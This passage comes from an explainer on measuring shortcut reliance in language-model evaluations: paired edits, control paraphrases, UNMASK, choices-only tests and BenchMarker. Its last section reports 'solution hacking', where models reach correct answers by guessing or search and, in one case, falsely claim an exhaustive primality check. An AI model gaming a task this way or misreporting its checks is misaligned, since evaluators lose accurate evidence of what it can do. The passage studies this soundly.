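which is the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses to compare prompts on the same 164 programming problems. In the invented exam, b is 35 and c is 8, so the statistic is 27²/43, or about 17. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the p-value here is about 0.00004. With only a handful of switches, the reviewer should use the exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided split.

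Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If the reviewer had treated the edited questions as a separate group, z would have been 3.1. The square root of McNemar's statistic, which is on the same scale, is 4.1. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models and found that the paired test needed fewer questions for every pair, by a median factor of 2.15.

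The cue effect measures how the model's choice of one particular answer changes, so it doesn't show how many errors the cue causes. The model chooses the shortened option 27 fewer times overall. If all 27 choices moved to the right answer and nothing else changed, the error rate on these questions would fall from 40% to about 29%. If they all moved to other wrong options, the error rate would stay at 40%, and length would have affected only which wrong answer the model gave. So the reviewer should report accuracy alongside the cue effect.

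The remaining 33 choices are more than the 20 or so that each wrong option would get at the error rate of the questions without the cue, so something other than length probably also leads the model to pick these options. In this invented exam, both the shortcut and the confounding seem to be real.

### A control edit of the same size

The edit changed 43 choices, but any rewording might have changed some of them. The model may also have favored the original wording for another reason, such as the phrase appearing in its training text. To check, the reviewer makes a *control edit*, which changes as much of the option's wording as the first edit did but leaves it clearly the longest option.

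In the invented exam, the model chooses that option 60 times before the control edit and 58 times after it, with 12 switches away and 10 towards. McNemar's statistic is 4/22, or about 0.2, which is far from significant. The control edit produces about half as many switches as the shortening, but they almost cancel out. The model is therefore sensitive to rewording in general, but this doesn't explain why it chooses the option less often after the shortening. The most direct comparison is between the two edited versions. The model chooses the option 58 times after the control edit and 33 times after the shortening, a difference of about 10 percentage points. The reviewer can apply McNemar's test to that pair as well.

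Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a missing control can mislead. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but without the paraphrase control, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

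They then reexamined an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had concluded that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, all for adding colorful language in the smaller of two Llama models. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

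The size of the control edit matters because larger paraphrases changed more answers. When the smaller model was asked whether the patient could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed about 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed about 14%. A reviewer who replaces half of an option's words therefore can't use a one-word change as her control.

Asking the unedited question repeatedly isn't an adequate control either, because it measures how much the model's answers vary between samples but not how sensitive the model is to wording. Yang and colleagues checked 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 14 showed effects larger than sampling noise. Twelve of these 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with a paraphrase.

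The paraphrase test can detect some effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. But a null result still needs careful interpretation, because a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, which raises the baseline that the cue's effect must exceed. The medical samples were also small.

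Counting changed answers can miss a small effect that always goes in the same direction. In another test, the model Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the text did. But the model's probabilities showed a clear bias. Making the person female reduced the log-odds of "professor", a measure of how strongly the model favored that answer, by about half a unit, which was usually too little to change the answer. Anyone who can see a model's probabilities should compare those as well as the final answers, though many commercial models don't provide them.

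### UNMASK, from suspicion to verdict

Ravuru and Srivastava combined most of these steps in their program UNMASK. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that they had trained as *classifiers*, meaning that the models assign a label to a text. The main task was natural language inference, with training data from MultiNLI. UNMASK proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes cues, each with a line of code that can detect it. From 5,000 examples it proposed 625 cues, of which 172 remained after the program had removed duplicates and faulty code.
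2. Fisher's exact test checks whether each cue goes with a particular label, with a correction for the false discovery rate. The program repeats the test on examples kept aside and selects the ten highest-scoring cues among those that pass both times.
3. A screening test looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different right label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier still gives the usual label more often there than on examples without the cue, the cue goes on to the next step. All ten cues passed for both classifiers.
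4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue while keeping the right label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label of the edited text without knowing what it should be. GPT-4o gets feedback on rejected edits and tries again.
5. The program compares the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label before and after each edit.

UNMASK counts a cue as causally used if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the change is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. It also requires the change to be in the expected direction, but a fall of more than 3 points already satisfies that condition.

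BERT met the conditions for nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa for six. Each model met them for the same cues in all three of its training runs. The table shows six of the cues. An odds ratio of 10 means the odds of the label are ten times as high when the cue is present. The changes in probability are for BERT.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
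|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "nothing", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
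| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are the best evidence here that a correlation in the data doesn't determine what a model learns. Both classifiers trained on the same data, and UNMASK tested them on the same edits. For the three cues that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on average, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

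It's still unclear whether BERT uses the cue with the highest odds ratio, although Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a strong correlation that neither classifier exploits. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points after the edits, more than it did for two of the cues that passed. This cue failed because the change wasn't significant, and only 27 pairs of examples were available to test it. The test's power was 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three.

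UNMASK also found no causally used cues in sentiment classification. On two sets of film reviews, it selected words such as "terrible" and "superb", and had enough examples to test five cues on one set and eight on the other. BERT's probabilities changed by less than 1 point on average on each set. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that BERT is supposed to classify. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o had to leave or add other words that conveyed it. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't need those words when the sentiment stays the same. It comes from a single training run of one model.

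### How far to trust UNMASK's edits

A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that the label was still correct in 94. For natural language inference, it was still correct in 45 of 50. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral example.

If a tenth of the edits changed the correct label, even a classifier that understood the sentences perfectly should lower its probability for the old label on those edits. This could reduce the average by up to 10 points without any shortcut, as much as several of the measured changes. Faulty edits are unlikely to explain BERT's reaction to three of the cues, because RoBERTa, the more accurate of the two classifiers, barely reacted to the same edits. This comparison doesn't rule out faulty edits for the six cues that both classifiers reacted to.

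The edits also often removed several cues at once. In one example, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis is that neither kind may because no one knows the style. A single edit removed four of the ten cues from this pair. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the measured effect is then an upper bound for each cue, since the other cues may have contributed to it.

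When researchers edited online comments to remove one cue at a time, nine of the ten cues still passed for BERT. The tenth, interjections and exclamatory words, had passed only in combination with other cues.

The upper bound also holds only if the edit removes the cue completely. In the temple example, the new hypothesis is that the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. This is still a negation, but the edit passed the check because "cannot" isn't on the program's list of negation words. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", edits like this one will understate its reliance on negation.

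UNMASK compares each edited example with its original but not with a control edit. Random sensitivity to wording can raise or lower the probability, so it should mostly cancel out in the averages, but a systematic side effect of GPT-4o's rewriting would not.

All of the verified results concern small classifiers trained on the same datasets that UNMASK searched for artifacts. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which cues these models use, so they could check UNMASK's findings. They also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found cues such as long answers and apologies, but they didn't test whether any reward model uses them. The results therefore provide little evidence about which cues a large general-purpose model uses when it answers exam questions.

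### Adding a cue

A reviewer can also start with questions that lack the cue and add it. This avoids relying on an exam author's choices about where the cue appears. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, did this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question twice, once as it stood and once after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The effect is

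P(answer = X with the cue) − P(answer = X without the cue)

The cue effect was 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. Without the cue, the models already chose the option it names about 22% of the time, partly because they tend to favor early options. With the cue, Qwen3-1.7B chose that option about 90% of the time, so reporting that figure alone would have overstated the effect by about 22 percentage points.

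This measurement had no neutral sentence as a control, but general sensitivity to added text could hardly explain shifts of more than 60 points towards the one option that the sentence named. Giving weight to the expert's opinion is a shortcut if the task is to work out the answer from the question alone, but it is reasonable if the model is supposed to use all the information in front of it.

Eftekharizadeh mainly wanted to know whether a model's later explanation of its answer draws on the cue, but the edits were harder to interpret for this question. The model had to explain why it chose X, while the expert's sentence named either X or a different wrong option. Changing the named option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, and Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design can't separate these two effects.

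Some tests had to replace the cue with neutral text of the same length. An earlier version deleted the sentence containing the cue, which shifted the position of all the text after it and made the results unusable.

### Edits that change more than the cue

Shortening an option usually removes information as well as words, and the missing detail may have made the option plausible or easy to reject. The control edit described above doesn't solve this problem because it leaves the amount of detail about the same.

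Reber and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to make their edits. They asked it to rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered it by two points if the vowel were assumed to be the only change.

To solve this, they rewrote the review again, restoring the opening vowel, and compared the two rewrites. Neither had typos, and both scored −5.6, so the opening vowel made no difference. The method works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. When the researchers applied it to several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than plain comparisons had suggested. They concluded that the reported "length bias" of reward models may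 be mostly due to confounding.

The reviewer of the invented exam could do the same by shortening the longest option, padding the short version without adding information, and comparing the model's answers to the two versions. Any detail lost in the first edit would be missing from both. The padding might still affect the model's answers, for example by making the option sound vague.

Matton and colleagues also compare edited versions with each other, measuring a shortcut's strength as the average shift in the model's log-odds between two versions that differ in the cue. They warn that one version may need a longer or less fluent rewrite than the other. One sign of this is that the model consistently assigns much higher probability to one version's text, although this can happen for other reasons.

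Removing the cue in several ways also helps. The reviewer could shorten the longest option in one version and lengthen the other options in another. These edits have different side effects, so if both make the model choose the originally longest option less often, and by a similar amount, length is the most likely explanation. Whoever writes the edits should also vary their wording, because crowd workers who rely on simple editing patterns may change only a few of the features that matter (*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, 2021).

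With enough versions of the same question, researchers can partly separate the effect of length from the effect of detail. In the bird test by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.2% with four long descriptions, about 8 points higher than with four short ones, so the extra detail helped when no option stood out for its length. But when only the wrong descriptions were long, accuracy was nearly 18 points lower than with four short ones. More detail about the wrong species should usually make those descriptions easier to reject, so this drop probably understates the effect of length, unless many of the added details happened to fit the bird in the photograph.

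The same study suggests that models can rely more on a cue when questions are harder. The models' preference for long options grew stronger when the researchers blurred the photographs and weaker when they added the species names to the descriptions. For the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, making only the right description short lowered accuracy by 38.3 points compared with four long descriptions, but by only 25.4 points when the names were included. So a model may choose by length mainly when it can't work out the answer. If the reviewer has students' results for the invented exam, she can use them to calculate the cue effect separately for easy and hard questions, since an average over all 240 could hide a large effect on the hard ones.

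## What does it show if a model can answer without seeing the question?

A reviewer has to suspect a particular cue to make a paired edit, but a *partial-input test* can show that cues exist before anyone has identified one. The tester removes an essential part of every input, such as the question on a multiple-choice exam, and has a model answer from the rest. If the model does better than chance, the remaining part must contain hints about the right answers. In the invented exam, for example, a test-taker who saw only the options could pick the clearly longest one in the 400 questions that have one and guess in the other 400. The expected score would be 160 + 100 correct out of 800, or 32.5%, compared with 25% for guessing throughout.

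### Hypothesis-only and choices-only tests

Researchers run these tests in two ways. The older way is to remove the same part from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. This mainly tests the dataset, because the model can learn whatever giveaways the training examples contain. The newer way is to ask an existing language model to answer from the incomplete input, which tests what that model can do without special training.

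The older method became standard in natural language inference. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied it to ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model beat always giving the most common label. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, slightly more than the premise-blind classifier of Gururangan and colleagues. On SPR it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which saw both sentences. Some giveaways came from the way a dataset was built. In FN+, a program had made hypotheses by swapping single words, and bad swaps produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". A model could label these "not entailed" just because they are ungrammatical. Hypothesis-only models are still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses one to help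 train another model to rely less on artifacts.

In a choices-only test, a model sees the options of a multiple-choice question but not the question itself. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

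Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it was only prompted with the options, compared with 41% after training. The 41% is therefore better evidence about MMLU-Pro than about how Qwen3-4B normally behaves. Prompting can also make a dataset look better than it is. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better, at 93% against 87%.

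### What a right answer establishes

If a model gets an item right without the question, it didn't need the question to get that item right. It may simply have been lucky, so a score of 39% doesn't mean that 39% of the items are answerable from the options. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance level of c,

s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

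This gives the following estimates for the benchmarks that Chandak and colleagues tested:

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy without the question (%) | Estimated share answerable from the options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the image also withheld) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
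| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

The estimates are rough because hints can also be weak and spread over many items. The 32.5% in the invented exam would give an estimate of 10% of the items, although length doesn't settle the answer to any single item.

A model that can answer without the question, and not just by luck, may still use the question when it has it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) quotes four options from a science exam: oil, coal, trees and aluminum. A model given only these options might pick trees, as the one renewable resource. If the question does ask for a renewable resource, the model will pick trees whether or not it reads the question. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the question. If the new question asks which option is a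 metal, a model that reads it should pick aluminum, while one that ignores it will still pick trees.

### Changing the part the model could do without

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this kind of experiment on NLI. They trained one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which scored 70%, and another on both sentences, which scored 91%. They then picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain artifacts. In 300 of these, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct.

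One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. It contradicted the original premise, in which she was walking an ox in a lush green field. The new premise, in which she sits on an ox as it carries her through the middle of the Sahara, entails it. As in a contrast set, the hypothesis is unchanged, so any giveaway in its wording still points to the old label, "contradiction".

The model that saw both sentences gave the new label for about 73% of the edited examples. It also scored about 75% on another 300 edited examples from a related task, judging whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24% on the two sets, so the edits had not introduced obvious new giveaway words.

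These results show that a model trained on data with artifacts doesn't necessarily ignore the premise. But a model can use the premise in most cases and still give too much weight to a cue in the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, but their own figures show only 42% accuracy on the 50 examples where an edit changed the correct label from neutral to entailment, compared with 76% to 90% for the other five kinds of change. Wording typical of neutral hypotheses may have lowered the model's accuracy on the neutral-to-entailment edits, or those edits may have been harder to judge.

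### Patterns that only the whole input reveals

A model that fails a partial-input test doesn't clear the dataset either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting a giveaway in SNLI. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pair according to the label:

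| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither the premise's word nor the hypothesis's word helps predict the label by itself. A model that sees both words can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

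Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the unaltered SNLI data. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra noun was "camera". The model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction, probably because people near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a human reader, but it is sometimes useful. In another example, the noun was "train" and the hypothesis was about a boy playing with toys. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect legitimate evidence.

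Such cues matter in practice. In the experiments with UNMASK, BERT responded strongly to the number of words shared by the premise and hypothesis, which a model cannot count if it sees only one of them. In a multiple-choice exam, a choices-only test would miss a preference for options that repeat words from the question.

### Twelve language models without the question

The models in the NLI experiments could do little more than match patterns, so their success without the premise almost certainly came from giveaways. Large language models know far more and can reason about what the missing part might be. *Artifacts or Abduction*, an earlier paper by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, found that, given only the answer options, four language models did better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 tests, by up to 33 percentage points. The paper found no evidence that memorising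 test questions was enough to explain these results.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger then asked how models answer without seeing the question. They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 random questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions allowed "any strategy necessary".

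All 12 models scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 did best on ARC, with 55.7%. These are the choices-only scores of six of the other models, in percent, where guessing would give about 25%:

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
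| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the answer choices, compared with 25 or 27 when they also saw the question (the paper gives both figures). Setting GPT-5 mini to reason for longer improved its score without the question only slightly.

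On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better when they saw the question, so hints in the options can't account for most of their usual performance. But on SuperGPQA, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with or without the question when they didn't use reasoning. This is a warning sign of shortcut reliance, though the models could have answered different questions correctly in each condition. When these models did use reasoning, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened.

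To learn about the strategies, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards its answer) from choices-only attempts at ARC questions, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently and agreed 93% of the time. They sorted the strategies into five types:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, for example because spiders don't eat grass
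- noticing patterns, such as three options being non-renewable resources
- guessing the missing question and answering it
- using shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Only the last of these bypasses the knowledge that the exam is meant to test. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were less likely to end in a right answer, but there was no clear relationship on MMLU. When a model guessed the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although no guess reproduced the original wording. Their analysis also depends on the traces reflecting how the models reached their answers.

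### Is it a flaw if the model works out the question?

Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model or the benchmark. If a model is given only the choices oil, coal, trees and aluminum, infers that the question is about renewable resources and picks trees, it has used the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

Chandak and colleagues have a different objection, which this defence doesn't address. They want benchmarks to measure whether a model can produce a right answer, because users need that, and a multiple-choice exam only tests whether it can tell a right answer from wrong ones. They propose asking the question without the options and having a second model compare the answer with the answer key. On difficult mathematics problems, this grading agreed almost perfectly with a reliable automatic check of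 free answers (0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement for multiple-choice grading was only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options.

However, that gap doesn't measure shortcut reliance, because options also help a model that reads the question carefully, for instance by showing that its calculation must contain a mistake. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options and found that reasoning models are especially good at using the options. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably remove the advantage. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not use choices-only shortcuts when it can see the question. Their alternative also has a drawback, because more than half of the questions they examined in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond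 were too vague without the options or had several right answers.

The disagreement is largely about what the exam is for. Inferring the question from the options is mostly harmless if the exam is meant to test knowledge of science, but when it is meant to predict how well a model answers open questions, any help from the options inflates the score.

### BenchMarker: separating guesses from inferences

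*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates the distinction. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. Another model judges whether each guess matches the original. A guess counts as a match if it is close enough that someone who could answer it could probably answer the original. BenchMarker flags a shortcut when at least two of the three models answer correctly but guess a question that doesn't match. The judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 questions.

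BenchMarker's developers applied it to 12 benchmarks. The table shows eight of them:

| Benchmark | Right without the question (%) | Flagged as a shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | 84 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52 | 23 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| SuperGPQA | 27 | 10 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22 | 20 |
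| Average of all 12 | 48 | 13 |

The drop from 48% to 13% supports the view that choices-only accuracy greatly overstates the number of shallow shortcuts. The 13% is less reliable as an estimate of their number, because the method can overcount or undercount them.

BenchMarker can flag lucky guesses. On MMLU, the three models got roughly 40% of the questions right with a matching guess. If all three had guessed blindly and independently on the other 60%, at least two would have been right on about a sixth of those, or 9% of all questions. BenchMarker flagged the same share, so luck alone could explain the MMLU result.

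BenchMarker can also miss real shortcuts, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. Suppose a model picks "trees" only because the word looks out of place. When asked to guess the question, it will naturally produce one whose answer is "trees", which may well match the original. BenchMarker would count this as inferring the question.

The developers also tested ten models with the whole question visible. The models averaged 73% on the flagged questions and 77% on the others. If they often relied on these shortcuts in normal use, they should score higher on the flagged questions, where the shortcut leads to the right answer, unless those questions are harder to begin with. Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of the ten models.

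### From a flagged item to a paired edit

A reviewer investigating a particular model can use a partial-input test to find items worth editing. She can collect the items that the model gets right without the question and look for a property that is more common among them than among the other items. She can then make two kinds of edit and test the model on the complete edited items, including the question.

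One test is to keep the options and change the question so that a different option becomes right, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with premises. If the model keeps its old answer on many items, it is neglecting the question. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can also measure how far the question shifts them. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a score based on this idea.

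The other is to keep the question and remove the suspected cue from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example where the missing question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. From the options alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, because the refrigerator, the frying pan and the glass bottle all belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. This edit identifies the cue the model used without the question. The reviewer would have to repeat the edit with the question in place to find out whether the cue also affects the model's answers on the real exam.

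## Can a model's written reasoning reveal a shortcut?

Error counts miss every shortcut that leads to a right answer, and a reviewer must already suspect a cue to test it with paired edits. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reviewer can also check that reasoning, which may show that a right answer came from a guess.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used a panel of language models to search thousands of written solutions to science problems for what they call *solution hacking*. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but an essential step uses something easier, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the ability the problem is meant to test. This can happen even when the problem's wording contains no cue.

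A solution with the right answer counts as a hack if it meets three criteria:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, and not just some incidental value.
- The method bypasses the tested ability. An unusual but legitimate way of using that ability is fine.
- The reasoning doesn't establish the answer. It shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions.

For example, one chemistry problem asked for a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fit, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In a solution to a similar problem, a model first derived an equation for the metal's mass from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count the first solution as a hack and the second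 as clean, although both involved testing candidates.

Ren and colleagues' main example is harder to classify. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of primes until the product matched. They call this a hack because the model searched instead of using the intended number theory, and checked only that the product matched. Whether search is acceptable depends on what the problem is for. But the objection to the check is weak, because a whole number has only one prime factorization, so any six primes with the right product must be the answer.

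### More hacks on harder problems

Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from contests and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). For comparison, Ren and colleagues collected 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. They flagged 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions.

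These are percentages of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although only a solution with a right answer can count as a hack. Part of the increase comes from the choice of models, because only leading models attempted the easy problems. With only the strongest current version of each model family included, the rates still rise steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain how often the judges flagged solutions. They flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, a very difficult physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that the formulas PHYBench asks for are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

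The table shows seven of the eleven models. The last column counts only answers that were right and not flagged. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, right answers only | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
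| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Across the eleven models, the judges flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers. Gemini's figure is low partly because Gemini is also one of the three judges, along with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Two of the three must normally agree to flag a solution, but no model judges its own work, so a Gemini solution is flagged only if both of the others agree.

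Ren and colleagues also instructed the three panel models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were right and not flagged fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. However, the instruction described what an acceptable solution looks like, so the models may have avoided some flags by writing differently. They also gave up on some physics problems they could otherwise have solved legitimately.

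### A third of the flags were wrong

To check how reliable the judges were, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each solution went to one expert, who labelled it without knowing the judges' verdict and then reviewed their own labels. With only one expert per solution, nobody can tell how often two experts would have agreed.

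The published comparison covers 293 of these solutions. The experts called 35.2% of them hacks, and the panel flagged 32.4%. These rates look reassuringly close, but the panel had caught only 61.2% of the experts' hacks. So 0.612 × 35.2%, or about 21.5% of the solutions, were correctly flagged hacks. The remaining 10.9% were false alarms, which is a third of all flags. The percentages for each subject also allow us to work out the counts:

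| Subject | Hacks according to experts | Flags by the panel | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 | 43 | 34 | 9 | 11 |
| Physics | 26 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Chemistry | 32 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 103 | 95 | 63 | 32 | 40 |

In chemistry, more than half of the flags were wrong. The panel agreed with the experts on 64.9% of the chemistry solutions, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 67%.

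Some of the judge's errors came from assessing how a solution looked instead of redoing the work. One solution claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the first version of the judge accepted the claim. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. False alarms included honest mistakes that looked like fabrication and complete case-by-case proofs that looked like blind enumeration.

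The choice of judge matters as well. When the three models judged the same 300 solutions, Claude flagged 25.8%, Gemini 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%.

### Are the reported rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues argue that all their rates are lower bounds because, in every subject, the panel missed more hacks than it falsely flagged. But the difference between 40 misses and 32 false alarms is far from significant (McNemar's test gives 8²/72, or about 0.9), so the experts' labels don't establish that this panel undercounts.

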